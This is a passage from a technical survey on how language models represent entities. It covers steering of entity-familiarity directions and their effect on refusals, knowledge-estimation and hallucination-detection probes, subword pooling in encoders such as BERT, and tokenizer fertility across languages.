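The number α sets how strongly a direction is added. The experiment used the chat versions of the models, which are trained to decline some questions they can't answer, and 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write along it, greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly.

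The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, but their directions also control refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training used a signal the base model already had.

The experiment is less informative about the last token because the researchers steered both the entity's last token and the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Steering only one of these would show where the direction has its effect. They also used large values of α, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. For the player Leo Barnhorst, Gemma 2 2B invented a birthplace in Berlin without steering and refused to answer at a strength of 200. At 500, within the range used in the main test, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its answer began with a meaningless fragment.

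The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

### Attention to familiar names

The directions also affect attribute extraction, the step in which attention copies a fact from the name to a later position. In Gemma 2 2B, one head that does this promotes "NBA" and "Clippers" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic". Such heads attended more strongly to the last token of known entities than of unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at that token reduced the heads' attention to the token, while adding the known-entity direction increased it.

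Any large change to a hidden state might disturb attention, so Ferrando and colleagues compared each chosen latent with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the chosen latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
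| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second-best unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B did much better than the best one, with 9 of 10. The results support a plausible explanation for some refusals, in which the model doesn't recognize a name, its attention heads extract little information from it, and no answer stands out. But the effect of a particular latent doesn't transfer reliably between models.

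### Known names as an exception to refusal

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, they replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a large set of interpretable features and traced how these features affect one another.

In their account, the model refuses by default. Features that lead to "can't answer" responses become active for any message in the chat format. When a name appears, a group of "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be on by default, strengthens them. If the model recognizes the entity, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and it can answer.

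The researchers tested this with two questions about which sport a person plays. The model didn't recognize the name Michael Batkin, and it normally apologized and said it had found no record of him. When they activated the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport instead, sometimes chess. For Michael Jordan, suppressing the same features sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

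The Karpathy error fits this account. His name activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model refused to name a paper. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of the known-answer features were active, and the model's response was that it couldn't confidently name a paper. A familiar name can therefore switch off a refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact, so a familiarity signal is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

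Activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan was not enough to cause a refusal, whereas in Gemma 2 2B the unknown-entity direction had the strong effect. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers found only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and that their examples are successful cases.

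### Estimating how much a model knows

Familiarity is a matter of degree, and two labels can't express it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe called KEEN to predict what share of questions about an entity a model will answer correctly. The prompt contains no question, only "This document describes" followed by the name. The probe reads the hidden state at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model:

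predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

Here z is the averaged state after rescaling, and θ holds the learned weights. The data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and the test entities were absent from training. Across six models, including GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2, the predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The same kind of probe also predicted the share of correct claims in a model-written biography, with a correlation of 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama.

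These correlations probably understate how well the probe works. With only five questions per entity, a model that can recall half of the facts about someone will often score 20% or 80% by chance, and no probe could predict that variation.

However, part of the probe's score may come from the type of entity. In a variant of the probe that reads the state through the model's vocabulary, tokens such as "Players", "Senator" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy. Pythia 12B answered 60% of the questions about the football club Aston Villa correctly, compared with an average of 35% for all entities. A probe could therefore do fairly well by learning that the model answers questions about football clubs accurately, without detecting how much information the model stores about each club. Measuring the correlation within one type of entity would show how well the probe distinguishes entities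 of the same type.

An experiment with further training gives better evidence that the probe responds to what the model has learned. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities, one at a time. Accuracy on questions about those entities rose by 0.16 on average, and the original probe's predictions rose by 0.18.

For other entities, the extra training lowered the model's accuracy, but the probe's predictions stayed about the same. Gottesman and Geva took 85 of these entities and copied the hidden states at their names from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping most of the later layers. Average accuracy on these entities had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, and the copying returned it almost to its original level. The facts were still present at the name, but the later layers had stopped producing them. The probe therefore estimates what information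 the model holds about an entity, which can differ from what it outputs.

KEEN gives one score per entity, so it might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't identify which ones the model will get wrong.

### Entities in the model's own text

In the studies so far, the researchers supplied the names, so they knew where each one ended. When a model writes a long answer, someone first has to find the entities in it and decide which are false.

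Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, to mark names, dates, places and citations in the finished text and label each as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. The researchers treated the last two as hallucinations and dropped any span they couldn't match to the original text. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

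Every token in a span receives the span's label, which is often too broad. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained their probe with a loss of two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ BCE(y_s, max p_i)

BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong yes-or-no prediction, p_i is the predicted probability that token i belongs to a hallucination, and y_i and y_s are the labels of the token and the span. The weight w_i makes tokens inside entities count ten times as much as others. The first sum runs over tokens, and the second runs over spans, using only the highest prediction in each, so one high-scoring token is enough to mark a span as false. During training, ω moves from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from every token to the highest-scoring token in each span. That token may be the last, as in the date, but the method doesn't assume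 that it is.

A program that reads the last token also has to detect where an entity ends. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train one probe to predict, at each token, whether that token belongs to the same entity as the previous one. In "Neil Young sang", the probe should give a high score at "Young" and a low one at "sang", so it detects the end of the name one token late. A second probe then reads the states across the whole span and estimates the probability that the span is false. The paper uses "entity" for any single checkable claim, so many of the spans are not names.

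Both studies label whether something is true in its context. The paper attributed to Karpathy is real and famous, so a familiarity signal at the end of its title might well be strong, but an annotator should label the citation false.

### Errors that draw on recalled knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises a general objection to detecting hallucinations from hidden states. It argues that these states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about an entity, and that a model can recall something and still be wrong. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city, or guess that an obscure person was born in Portland because it has to name some city.

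In one study, researchers gave 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To sort the errors, they blocked attention from later tokens to the name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

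They then trained detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the prompt's last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
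| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five detectors do well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. The sorting method guarantees part of this result because it selects associated errors for their reliance on the name, so a detector that measures reliance can't separate them from correct answers. The hidden-state results are more informative because those probes were trained directly on associated errors and correct answers and could have used any linear sign of falsehood. They still reached only 0.69. With 1,000 training examples of each kind, they should have found a strong signal, though they may have missed a weak one.

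Training a model to refuse also failed to separate associated errors from correct answers. Llama was trained to refuse prompts that led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

Associated errors make up a larger share of errors for well-known people. In the least viewed third of popularity levels, they were about 1% of all errors. In the most viewed group, they were nearly three in ten, with associated errors making up 14% of all answers and unassociated errors 34%. If users mostly ask about famous people and places, a detector's overall accuracy on a list of mostly obscure names will overstate how well it works for them.

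### The name's last token and the prompt's last token

In the Llama results, moving the probe from the name's last token to the end of the prompt raised AUROC by 0.02 for unassociated errors and 0.04 for associated ones. The gain may not come from the change in position, because the probe at the name used three consecutive layers, while the probe at the end used the final layer.

The gap may also be narrower because prompts like "The name of the father of Neil Young is" put the question before the name. The end of the prompt would probably have a larger advantage if the name came first.

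The size of the gap is uncertain for Mistral. The end of the prompt scored 0.92 on unassociated errors, but Cheang and colleagues give 0.81 for the name's last token in one table and 0.89 in another. The 0.81 may be a mix-up, because the second table gives the same figure for page views.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error after the question, just before the answer. In a chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B, they found a latent there that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. It separated correct from incorrect answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. This position is a better place to look for correctness than the name, since the model has processed the whole question by then. But some of the errors were about unfamiliar entities, so the separation may partly reflect familiarity.

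### Name frequency as a rival explanation

Models usually know more about entities that appear often in their training data. A signal that seems to measure knowledge might therefore only measure how common a name is. In the Llama results, page views alone reached 0.87 on unassociated errors, not far below the 0.91 for the hidden state at the name.

Gottesman and Geva compared the KEEN probe with page views, whose correlation with question-answering accuracy was only 0.25 to 0.32. But they used a correlation that measures how well a straight line fits, which puts raw page views at a disadvantage because they are extremely uneven. Taking the logarithm of page views, with a cutoff, raised their correlation with the accuracy of Vicuna's biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN. KEEN had a clearer lead in the other tests.

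Two predictors with similar scores may still carry different information. To find out, one can calculate the correlation between the probe and accuracy that remains after accounting for popularity:

r = (r_PA − r_PF r_FA) / √((1 − r_PF²)(1 − r_FA²))

For Vicuna's biographies, accuracy has a correlation of 0.66 with the probe's prediction and 0.65 with the logarithm of page views, but the paper doesn't give the correlation between the prediction and log page views. If it were 0.5, the prediction would still have a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy after controlling for log page views, so the probe would add a lot of information beyond popularity, but if it were 0.8, that figure would fall to 0.31.

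Ferrando and colleagues tested a related explanation, that their latents respond to how predictable a token is. The last token of a famous name is easy to predict from the ones before it. On ordinary web text, the correlation between the latents and the predicted probability of each token was at most 0.067, which they call negligible. But the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, so it can't have a large correlation with a property of all tokens. If the latent is treated as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens where it is active are more predictable than the others by almost 0.9 standard deviations. For the unknown-entity latent in the same model, the correlation was zero, so predictability doesn't explain that one. Comparing only the last tokens of names would be a better test for both latents.

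Page views are also a poor proxy for frequency because they count readers, not mentions in the training data. For models with public training data, researchers could count the mentions directly. They could then compare entities whose names appear equally often but about which the model can recall different amounts. If the familiarity signal still predicts recall among entities with equally common names, frequency can't be the whole explanation.

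The extra training in the KEEN study doesn't show whether the signal tracks how often the model has seen a name or what it can recall about it, because the Wikipedia paragraphs both repeated each name and gave facts about it. A cleaner experiment would train a model on invented people. Half of the names would appear in hundreds of sentences that reveal almost nothing, such as "Orla Venn arrived late", and the other half in perhaps twenty sentences that give a birthplace, an employer and a profession in varied wordings. Researchers would first check that the model can answer questions about the second group but not the first. A stronger signal for the first group would then mean that it mainly tracks exposure, and a stronger signal for the second that it tracks recall.

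A smaller test, which needs no training, is to ask Gemma 2 2B which sport "Michael Joordan" played. The model's unknown-entity latent is active on this misspelled name, but models can often recover a word from a typo. If the model still answers basketball, the latent is responding to the unfamiliar spelling rather than to a lack of facts about the man.

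## First, last or averaged subwords in encoder models

Encoders such as BERT don't use causal attention, so a word's first subword could represent the whole word just as well as its last. Researchers have to test which one to read.

Subword pooling turns the vectors of a word's subwords into one vector, for example by taking the first, the last or the average.

### Early practice

Researchers at first chose between these rules with little testing. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) reviews their choices. BERT's developers used the first subword to tag named entities and didn't explore other options. Hewitt and Manning averaged the subwords when they probed for syntax. Two papers on parsing found that the choice made no difference, and one used the first subword while the other used the last.

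The parsing result may not apply to probes, which can only read information already present at the piece they use. Training both parsers also updated BERT's weights, so BERT could learn to move information to whichever piece the parser read.

### Nine pooling methods in nine languages

Ács and colleagues compared nine pooling methods in two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which each have 12 layers and cover about 100 languages. They tested Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese and Korean. The choice of method matters more in some languages than in others because mBERT's tokenizer splits about 67% of Finnish words but only 14% of English ones.

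Three of the methods take the first subword, take the last, or join the vectors of the last two end to end. A fourth mixes the first and last using one learned weight. Three more take the sum, maximum or average in each dimension. The remaining two train a small network to combine the pieces. Attention pooling computes

v = Σ α_i u_i

where u_i is the vector of piece i, and the network gives each piece a weight α_i, with the weights adding up to one. The other network is an LSTM, which reads the pieces in order from both ends.

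The 14 morphological tasks covered case, gender and verb form in the six languages with suitable data. Each task had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, and no target word appeared in both sets. The researchers also tagged parts of speech and named entities in all nine languages. For each task, they trained a small classifier on the encoders' sixth layer and left the encoders fixed. The table shows the classifiers' average scores for five of the methods, with each task or language weighted equally.

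| Pooling | Morphology: mBERT | Morphology: XLM-R | Part of speech: mBERT | Part of speech: XLM-R | Entities: mBERT | Entities: XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.0 | 74.7 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Last | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 92.1 | 89.4 |
| Average | 84.8 | 86.7 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 90.3 |
| Attention | 87.5 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| LSTM | 85.6 | 86.6 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

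### Morphology

The difference was largest for the case of Finnish nouns, where the probe had to choose between 12 cases. With mBERT, the probe was right 33.0% of the time at the first subword and 90.7% at the last. With XLM-RoBERTa, it was right 49.6% and 94.4% of the time. Using the last subword of mBERT instead of the first also raised accuracy from 41.5% to 77.1% for the gender of Czech adjectives, and even for English verb forms it raised accuracy from 83.7% to 91.2%.

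Averaging can dilute information that is mainly in one subword. For Czech adjectives in mBERT, averaging gave only 63.0%, 14 points less than using the last subword. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) also argues against averaging because it gives every subword equal importance, and proposes learned weights.

The attention network gave the last subword the highest weight for 83.7% of test words in mBERT and 81.5% in XLM-RoBERTa. The first subword got the highest weight for only 6–7%. Most of the remaining words either had the highest weight on a middle subword or were words the tokenizer hadn't split. Attention pooling had the best average score, but it beat using the last subword by less than one point.

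The only exception was grammatical case in Arabic nouns. The first subword gave 76.5% accuracy in mBERT and 77.1% in XLM-RoBERTa, against 73.3% and 74.5% for the last. With 200 test words, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, so neither difference is convincing alone. But the attention network also gave the first subword the highest weight for 60% of these nouns in both models. Ács and colleagues suggest that modern Arabic often drops the case ending, and that the first subword is closest to the preceding word, which may be a preposition that determines the case.

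In most tasks, the accuracy gap between the first and last subwords was larger in the lower layers than in the higher ones, though the last subword was usually still more accurate in the higher layers. In the lower layers, the last subword was up to eight times as accurate as the first for Finnish noun case. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the first subword's accuracy was at most 12.5% at that point, which is close to guessing among 12 cases. It was well above that by the sixth layer, so the first position had received some of the missing information by then.

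### Parts of speech and named entities

For parts of speech, the methods differed much less, except that the first subword did badly in a few languages. In Korean, the first subword scored 84.8% in mBERT and the last scored 93.6%. Korean attaches particles and verb endings to the ends of words, which probably explains much of this gap.

XLM-RoBERTa's results for Chinese and Japanese show that an encoder can make a word's part of speech readable at a position that started with none of the word's characters. The model's tokenizer puts a marker before each word, and this marker is a separate token for 87% of Chinese words and 93% of Japanese ones, so the "first subword" often contains no part of the word. The probe still scored 92.6% for Chinese and 95.2% for Japanese at the first subword, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% at the last. This doesn't prove that the marker holds the whole word, because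 the surrounding sentence may be enough to guess many parts of speech.

In entity tagging, the first subword beat the last in all nine languages and with both models, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Ács and colleagues list the first subword as the best choice for this task, though their own results give the average and the LSTM a small lead over it. The first subword may help because it contains the capital letter that often marks a name. The tagger also has to decide whether a word begins a name or continues one, which depends partly on the word before it.

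The differences are similarly small in other tasks. *Transition-based Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing with Contextual Embeddings* (2022) used RoBERTa-large, an English encoder, to label words for a parser. Averaging the subwords gave 77.3% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a single "head" token.

### The follow-up in 42 languages

The morphological result held in a much larger study. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 tasks in 42 languages, covering the case, gender, number and tense of nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and verbs. They compared the first and last subwords in the same two encoders, and the last subword did better on the development data in 98% of tasks.

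The 98% figure counts how often the last subword won, so a tiny lead counts as much as the large one for Finnish noun case. The probe's input was a learned mix of all the layers, including the starting vectors. If the last subword is a case ending, its starting vector already contains that ending for the probe to use. The 98% therefore doesn't show that the last subword would win as often if the probe used only an upper layer.

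The follow-up also measured how much information comes from outside the word. Hiding the target word lowered mBERT's average accuracy from 90.4% to 75.8%, still far above the 41.0% from always guessing the most common answer. So a probe for morphology can often use both the form of the word and the grammar of the sentence around it.

To compare the sources, the researchers masked many combinations of words in each sentence and calculated each position's average contribution. For Arabic nouns, the preceding word contributed more than the noun itself. This supports Ács and colleagues' explanation for their exception, but it doesn't show that the first subword does better because it is next to that word.

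### Word meaning

Studies of word meaning have mostly favoured the average, but few of them compared it with both the first and last subwords. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tried taking the minimum, maximum or average of a word's subword vectors, or using only the last one. They did this for each word in many sentences and averaged the results into one fixed vector per word. They then checked whether pairs of words that people rate as similar also had similar vectors.

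Bommasani and colleagues found that averaging worked best in all the models they tested, including GPT-2, which is a decoder. The GPT-2 result may reflect the layers involved rather than a general weakness of the last subword under causal attention. With averaging, GPT-2's best results came almost entirely from its starting vectors and first three layers, and Busigin and Pinter found that language models assemble split words mostly within the first 6–30% of their layers. An average includes every subword at any depth, but the last subword may not yet include information from the whole word in those first three layers, and in the starting vectors it can't include any from the earlier subwords.

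Their test also included few split words. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, checked two of the four word lists from the earlier study and found that BERT's tokenizer left both words whole in 95–96% of the pairs. Pooling makes no difference for those pairs.

Garí Soler and colleagues therefore built a new dataset with many split words. They took similarity scores from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and computed each word's vector from ten sentences. They compared a plain average of the pieces, an average weighted by the length of each piece, and the longest piece alone. The scores below are correlations between BERT's similarities and WordNet's, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the pairs are identical. In each split pair, both words consist of several pieces.

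| Type of word | Unsplit pairs | Split pairs, average | Split pairs, longest piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one meaning | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Nouns with several meanings | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Verbs with one meaning | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Verbs with several meanings | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Averaging the subword vectors worked clearly better than using only the longest subword. The longest subword leaves out the rest of the word, and in BERT it is often the first one. Splitting a word usually made its vector somewhat worse, except for nouns with several meanings.

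BERT also rates two split words as more similar than two unsplit words with comparable WordNet scores. A similarity of 0.6 may be high for unsplit words but ordinary for split ones, so mixing the two in one test can change which pooling method appears best. For XLNet, another model the researchers tested, using the longest piece appeared to match or beat averaging when all pairs were scored together. Averaging usually did better when they scored each kind of pair separately.

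Pairs with split words generally did worse than unsplit pairs in BERT's lower layers but improved faster with depth, which suggests that encoders also need several layers to represent what a group of pieces means. The best layer differed between split and unsplit words, so using the same layer for both can put one group at a disadvantage.

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, averaged the subwords throughout their study of six languages, so it can't show whether another rule would have been better. Leaving out the special tokens that BERT adds around a text improved the results, and averaging over the lower layers worked much better than averaging over the upper ones. For words encoded without a sentence, the lower layers scored 0.561 on word similarity and the top six scored 0.218. That difference is larger than most of the differences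 between pooling methods, so the choice of layer may matter more than the pooling rule.

Averaging has since become a common default. For instance, *TransformerRanker* (2024), a software library for choosing between language models, averages a word's subwords unless the user asks for the first one.

### Suffixes or a summary of the word

The last subword's lead in morphology has two possible explanations. Most of the languages tested mark case, number and tense with suffixes, so the last subword often contains the feature being tested even before the encoder processes it. Alternatively, the encoder may collect information about the whole word at its last subword, as decoders do. Both explanations predict high accuracy from the last subword in Finnish, so that result can't distinguish between them.

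The starting vectors are more informative, because no piece has yet received anything from the others. When Acs and colleagues probed these vectors alone, average accuracy was already about 80% in mBERT and 82% in XLM-RoBERTa, and in nearly all tasks the probe used the last subword. Using all the layers raised these figures to 90.4% and 91.8%. Guessing gives 41.0%, so about four fifths of the final gain over guessing was available before the first attention layer, and a summary formed at the last piece can't explain that part. The gap between first and last also shrinks with depth, which fits the suffix explanation, since such a summary should make the gap grow.

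The last position also works better in a simpler network. Acs and colleagues trained an LSTM from scratch on each task's 2,000 sentences, which it read one character at a time in both directions. The forward half of the network has read the whole word at the last character, and the backward half has read it at the first. The design gives neither position an advantage, but the last character worked better in 82% of tasks. This is probably because the useful letters were near the end of the word, and LSTMs tend to retain recent input best.

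Earlier work on such networks sometimes defined "last" differently. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) joined the forward state at the last subword with the backward state at the first, so that both states covered the whole word. Its "last" results are therefore not a comparison of one position with another.

Some results that seem to show the last subword summarizing the whole word have a simpler explanation. For predicting the gender of German nouns, the last subword beat the first by 19 points in mBERT and 23 in XLM-RoBERTa. A noun's gender is fixed and need not show in its ending, but the ending is still a good clue. Nouns in "-ung" are feminine, those in "-chen" are neuter, and compounds take the gender of their last part. The last subword can therefore indicate gender even if the model never combines the pieces.

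The position of neighbouring words may also explain part of the last subword's large lead for Czech adjectives. According to the follow-up, the gender of a Czech adjective depends mostly on the next word, which is usually the noun it describes. The adjective's last subword is the closest to that noun, just as an Arabic noun's first subword is the closest to the preposition. This closeness would help if encoders pass information more easily between nearby positions.

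The best evidence that the last subword summarizes the word comes from a smaller test by Garí Soler and colleagues. They took words with no prefixes or suffixes and left out either the first or the last subword before averaging. In one group of pairs, one word was unsplit and the other had exactly two subwords, so leaving one out meant representing the split word by only its first or last subword. For nouns with one meaning, the correlation was 0.51 using only the last subword and 0.42 using only the first. For words with several meanings, the correlation was also higher using the last subword, by 0.03 for nouns and 0.02 for verbs.

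Suffixes can't explain this result. It may be partly due to BERT's vocabulary, in which the first piece of a split word can also begin or form other words. The "hitch" in "hitchhiking", for example, has a meaning of its own that could distort the vector. The differences for words with several meanings are also small enough to be noise. Across all 12 comparisons, leaving out the first piece was better in eight, worse in three and equal in one.

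The suffix explanation therefore accounts for most of the morphological results. In encoders, a word's last subword may also hold somewhat more of its meaning than the first, but the evidence is much weaker, and entity tagging results slightly favor the first subword.

### What a prefixing language would show

Neither morphological study included a language that relies heavily on prefixes. Ács and colleagues lacked the data for one and suggest Indonesian or Swahili for future work. Many Swahili nouns mark number with a prefix, as in "kitabu" (book) and "vitabu" (books). If the suffix explanation is right and the tokenizer separates the prefix from the rest of the word, number should be easier to read from the first subword than from the last. If the last subword instead summarizes the word, it should work at least as well as the first once the model has combined the pieces.

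Testing several layers would help separate the two explanations. In the starting vectors, the first piece should do best under either one, because only it contains the prefix. If it still does best in every later layer, the location of the affix matters most. If the last piece catches up, the model has moved the information there, and if it does better than the first, that would be good evidence that encoders favour the end of the word. If both pieces do equally well in the upper layers, the encoder has probably spread the information across the word.

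Swahili verbs would allow an even better comparison, because they mark the subject at the front and the passive near the end. A researcher could probe for both properties in the same words, which would rule out word length and frequency as explanations for any difference. They would also have to check where the tokenizer splits each word. If it splits "vitabu" into "vita" and "bu", the first piece contains more than the prefix, and a probe might rely on part of the noun's stem instead.

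The same experiment would be useful in a decoder. A prefix should be readable at the first subword from the earliest layers. If it becomes readable at the last subword only after a few layers, the model must have moved it there, which a test on suffixes can't show.

### Newer encoders and converted decoders

Since 2024, developers have increasingly turned decoders into encoders by letting each position attend in both directions and then training the model further. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes how this affects pooling. LLM2Vec, one such method, averages the token vectors. NV-Embed also removes the causal restriction but uses learned attention pooling. Qwen3 Embedding instead keeps causal attention and reads the last token.

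The best choice depends on the training as well as the attention pattern. *Text2Token* (2025) trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B to produce text representations and got better results with the last token, whereas LLM2Vec was better suited to the average. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025), which converted Google's Gemma, considered the first tokens, the last tokens, the average and attention pooling. The first tokens are an option after conversion because they can then draw on the whole text, and further training can teach the model to summarize the text in them, much as BERT does in its special first token.

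All of these systems represent a whole sentence or passage, so their results are weak evidence about how to read a single word. The last token of a passage is often a full stop or a special end token trained to act as a summary, while the last subword of a word in the middle of a sentence doesn't have that role. No one seems to have published a comparison of first, last and averaged subwords for word-level properties in a converted decoder, or repeated the 2021 study on a newer encoder.

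A converted decoder might still favour the last subword, since it learned to assemble words there before the conversion. A probe could check this using words that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split as "fo + lder" and "fo + od". If the preceding text is the same, the state at "fo" must be identical for both words before conversion. After conversion it can differ, and the probe could test whether it now identifies the word. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* compares pooling methods under both causal and bidirectional attention, using the same training recipe throughout, but on longer spans that contain questions and answer options. The same comparison on split words would show how much of the last subword's advantage comes from the attention pattern and how much from how the model was trained.

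## How splitting differs across tokenizers and languages

Most of the decoder experiments used English, where tokenizers leave most common words whole. In other languages the same tokenizer may split most words, sometimes into pieces smaller than a letter. Probes often do worse on heavily split words, but splitting isn't always the cause, because tokenizers mostly split words that are rare in their training text.

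### Measuring fragmentation

Fragmentation has two common measures. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word, and the split rate is the share of words with more than one token:

fertility = tokens / words

split rate = words with two or more tokens / words

Two invented tokenizers, A and B, split the sentence "Old maps of Glimbort puzzled historians" differently. A cuts "Glimbort" into four pieces and leaves the other words whole, while B cuts "Glimbort", "puzzled" and "historians" into two pieces each. Both produce nine tokens for six words, a fertility of 1.5 tokens per word, but A splits 17% of the words and B splits 50%. For fertility F and split rate s, the average number of pieces in a split word is (F − 1 + s) / s, which is four for A and two for B.

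Ács and colleagues computed both measures for the two encoders in their pooling study. The last column gives the share of words for which XLM-RoBERTa's word marker is a separate token.

| Language | mBERT, pieces per word | mBERT, split | XLM-R, pieces per word | XLM-R, split | XLM-R, separate marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 | 14.3% | 1.25 | 16.9% | 0.8% |
| German | 1.64 | 30.6% | 1.57 | 29.7% | 1.3% |
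| Arabic | 1.95 | 48.9% | 1.49 | 35.0% | 3.4% |
| Finnish | 2.32 | 67.3% | 1.86 | 53.0% | 2.3% |
| Korean | 2.44 | 75.7% | 2.16 | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| Chinese | 1.58 | 53.5% | 2.13 | 88.5% | 86.6% |
| Japanese | 1.60 | 43.0% | 2.25 | 94.6% | 92.9% |

By the formula above, a word that mBERT splits has about 2.7 pieces in English and 3.0 in Finnish. The languages therefore differ mainly in how often mBERT splits words.

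The 94.6% split rate for Japanese is misleading because a whole word counts as two tokens if its word-start marker stands alone. Without the separate markers, XLM-RoBERTa uses about 1.32 pieces per Japanese word, fewer than mBERT, so at most about 32% of the words can have more than one piece. Running the tokenizer on one word at a time also probably added markers where ordinary Japanese text, which has no spaces, would have none. The marker comes at the front of the word, so it doesn't affect which token is last, but anyone who groups words by number of pieces should leave it out.

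### Current tokenizers

*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured fertility for 11 tokenizers on translations of the same text. The table shows five of these tokenizers, including OpenAI's o200k.

| Language | BLOOM | Gemma 4 | Llama 4 | o200k | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| French | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.71 |
| Hausa | 1.91 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 2.12 |
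| Yoruba | 1.69 | 2.55 | 2.64 | 2.26 | 2.93 |

The figures come from *The African Language Tax* (2026). In English, the number of tokens per word hardly varies between tokenizers, so a study that compares them only on English text will miss the large gaps that can appear in other languages. On Ukrainian court documents, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports 2.43 tokens per word for Llama 4 and about 3.90 for Qwen 3.

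Fertility depends on how researchers define a word. If they split text at white space, a comma counts as part of the word before it but is usually a separate token, so fertility exceeds 1 even when the tokenizer leaves every word whole. In the data that Ács and colleagues used for morphology, a comma is a separate word, so their figures aren't directly comparable with counts based on white space.

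A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee fewer splits in a given language. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers on 100 languages and concluded that how developers divide a vocabulary among languages matters more than its size. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, but the sample text for each language used only 5.3% of them on average. Newer tokenizers don't always split less either. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than those in earlier Claude models.

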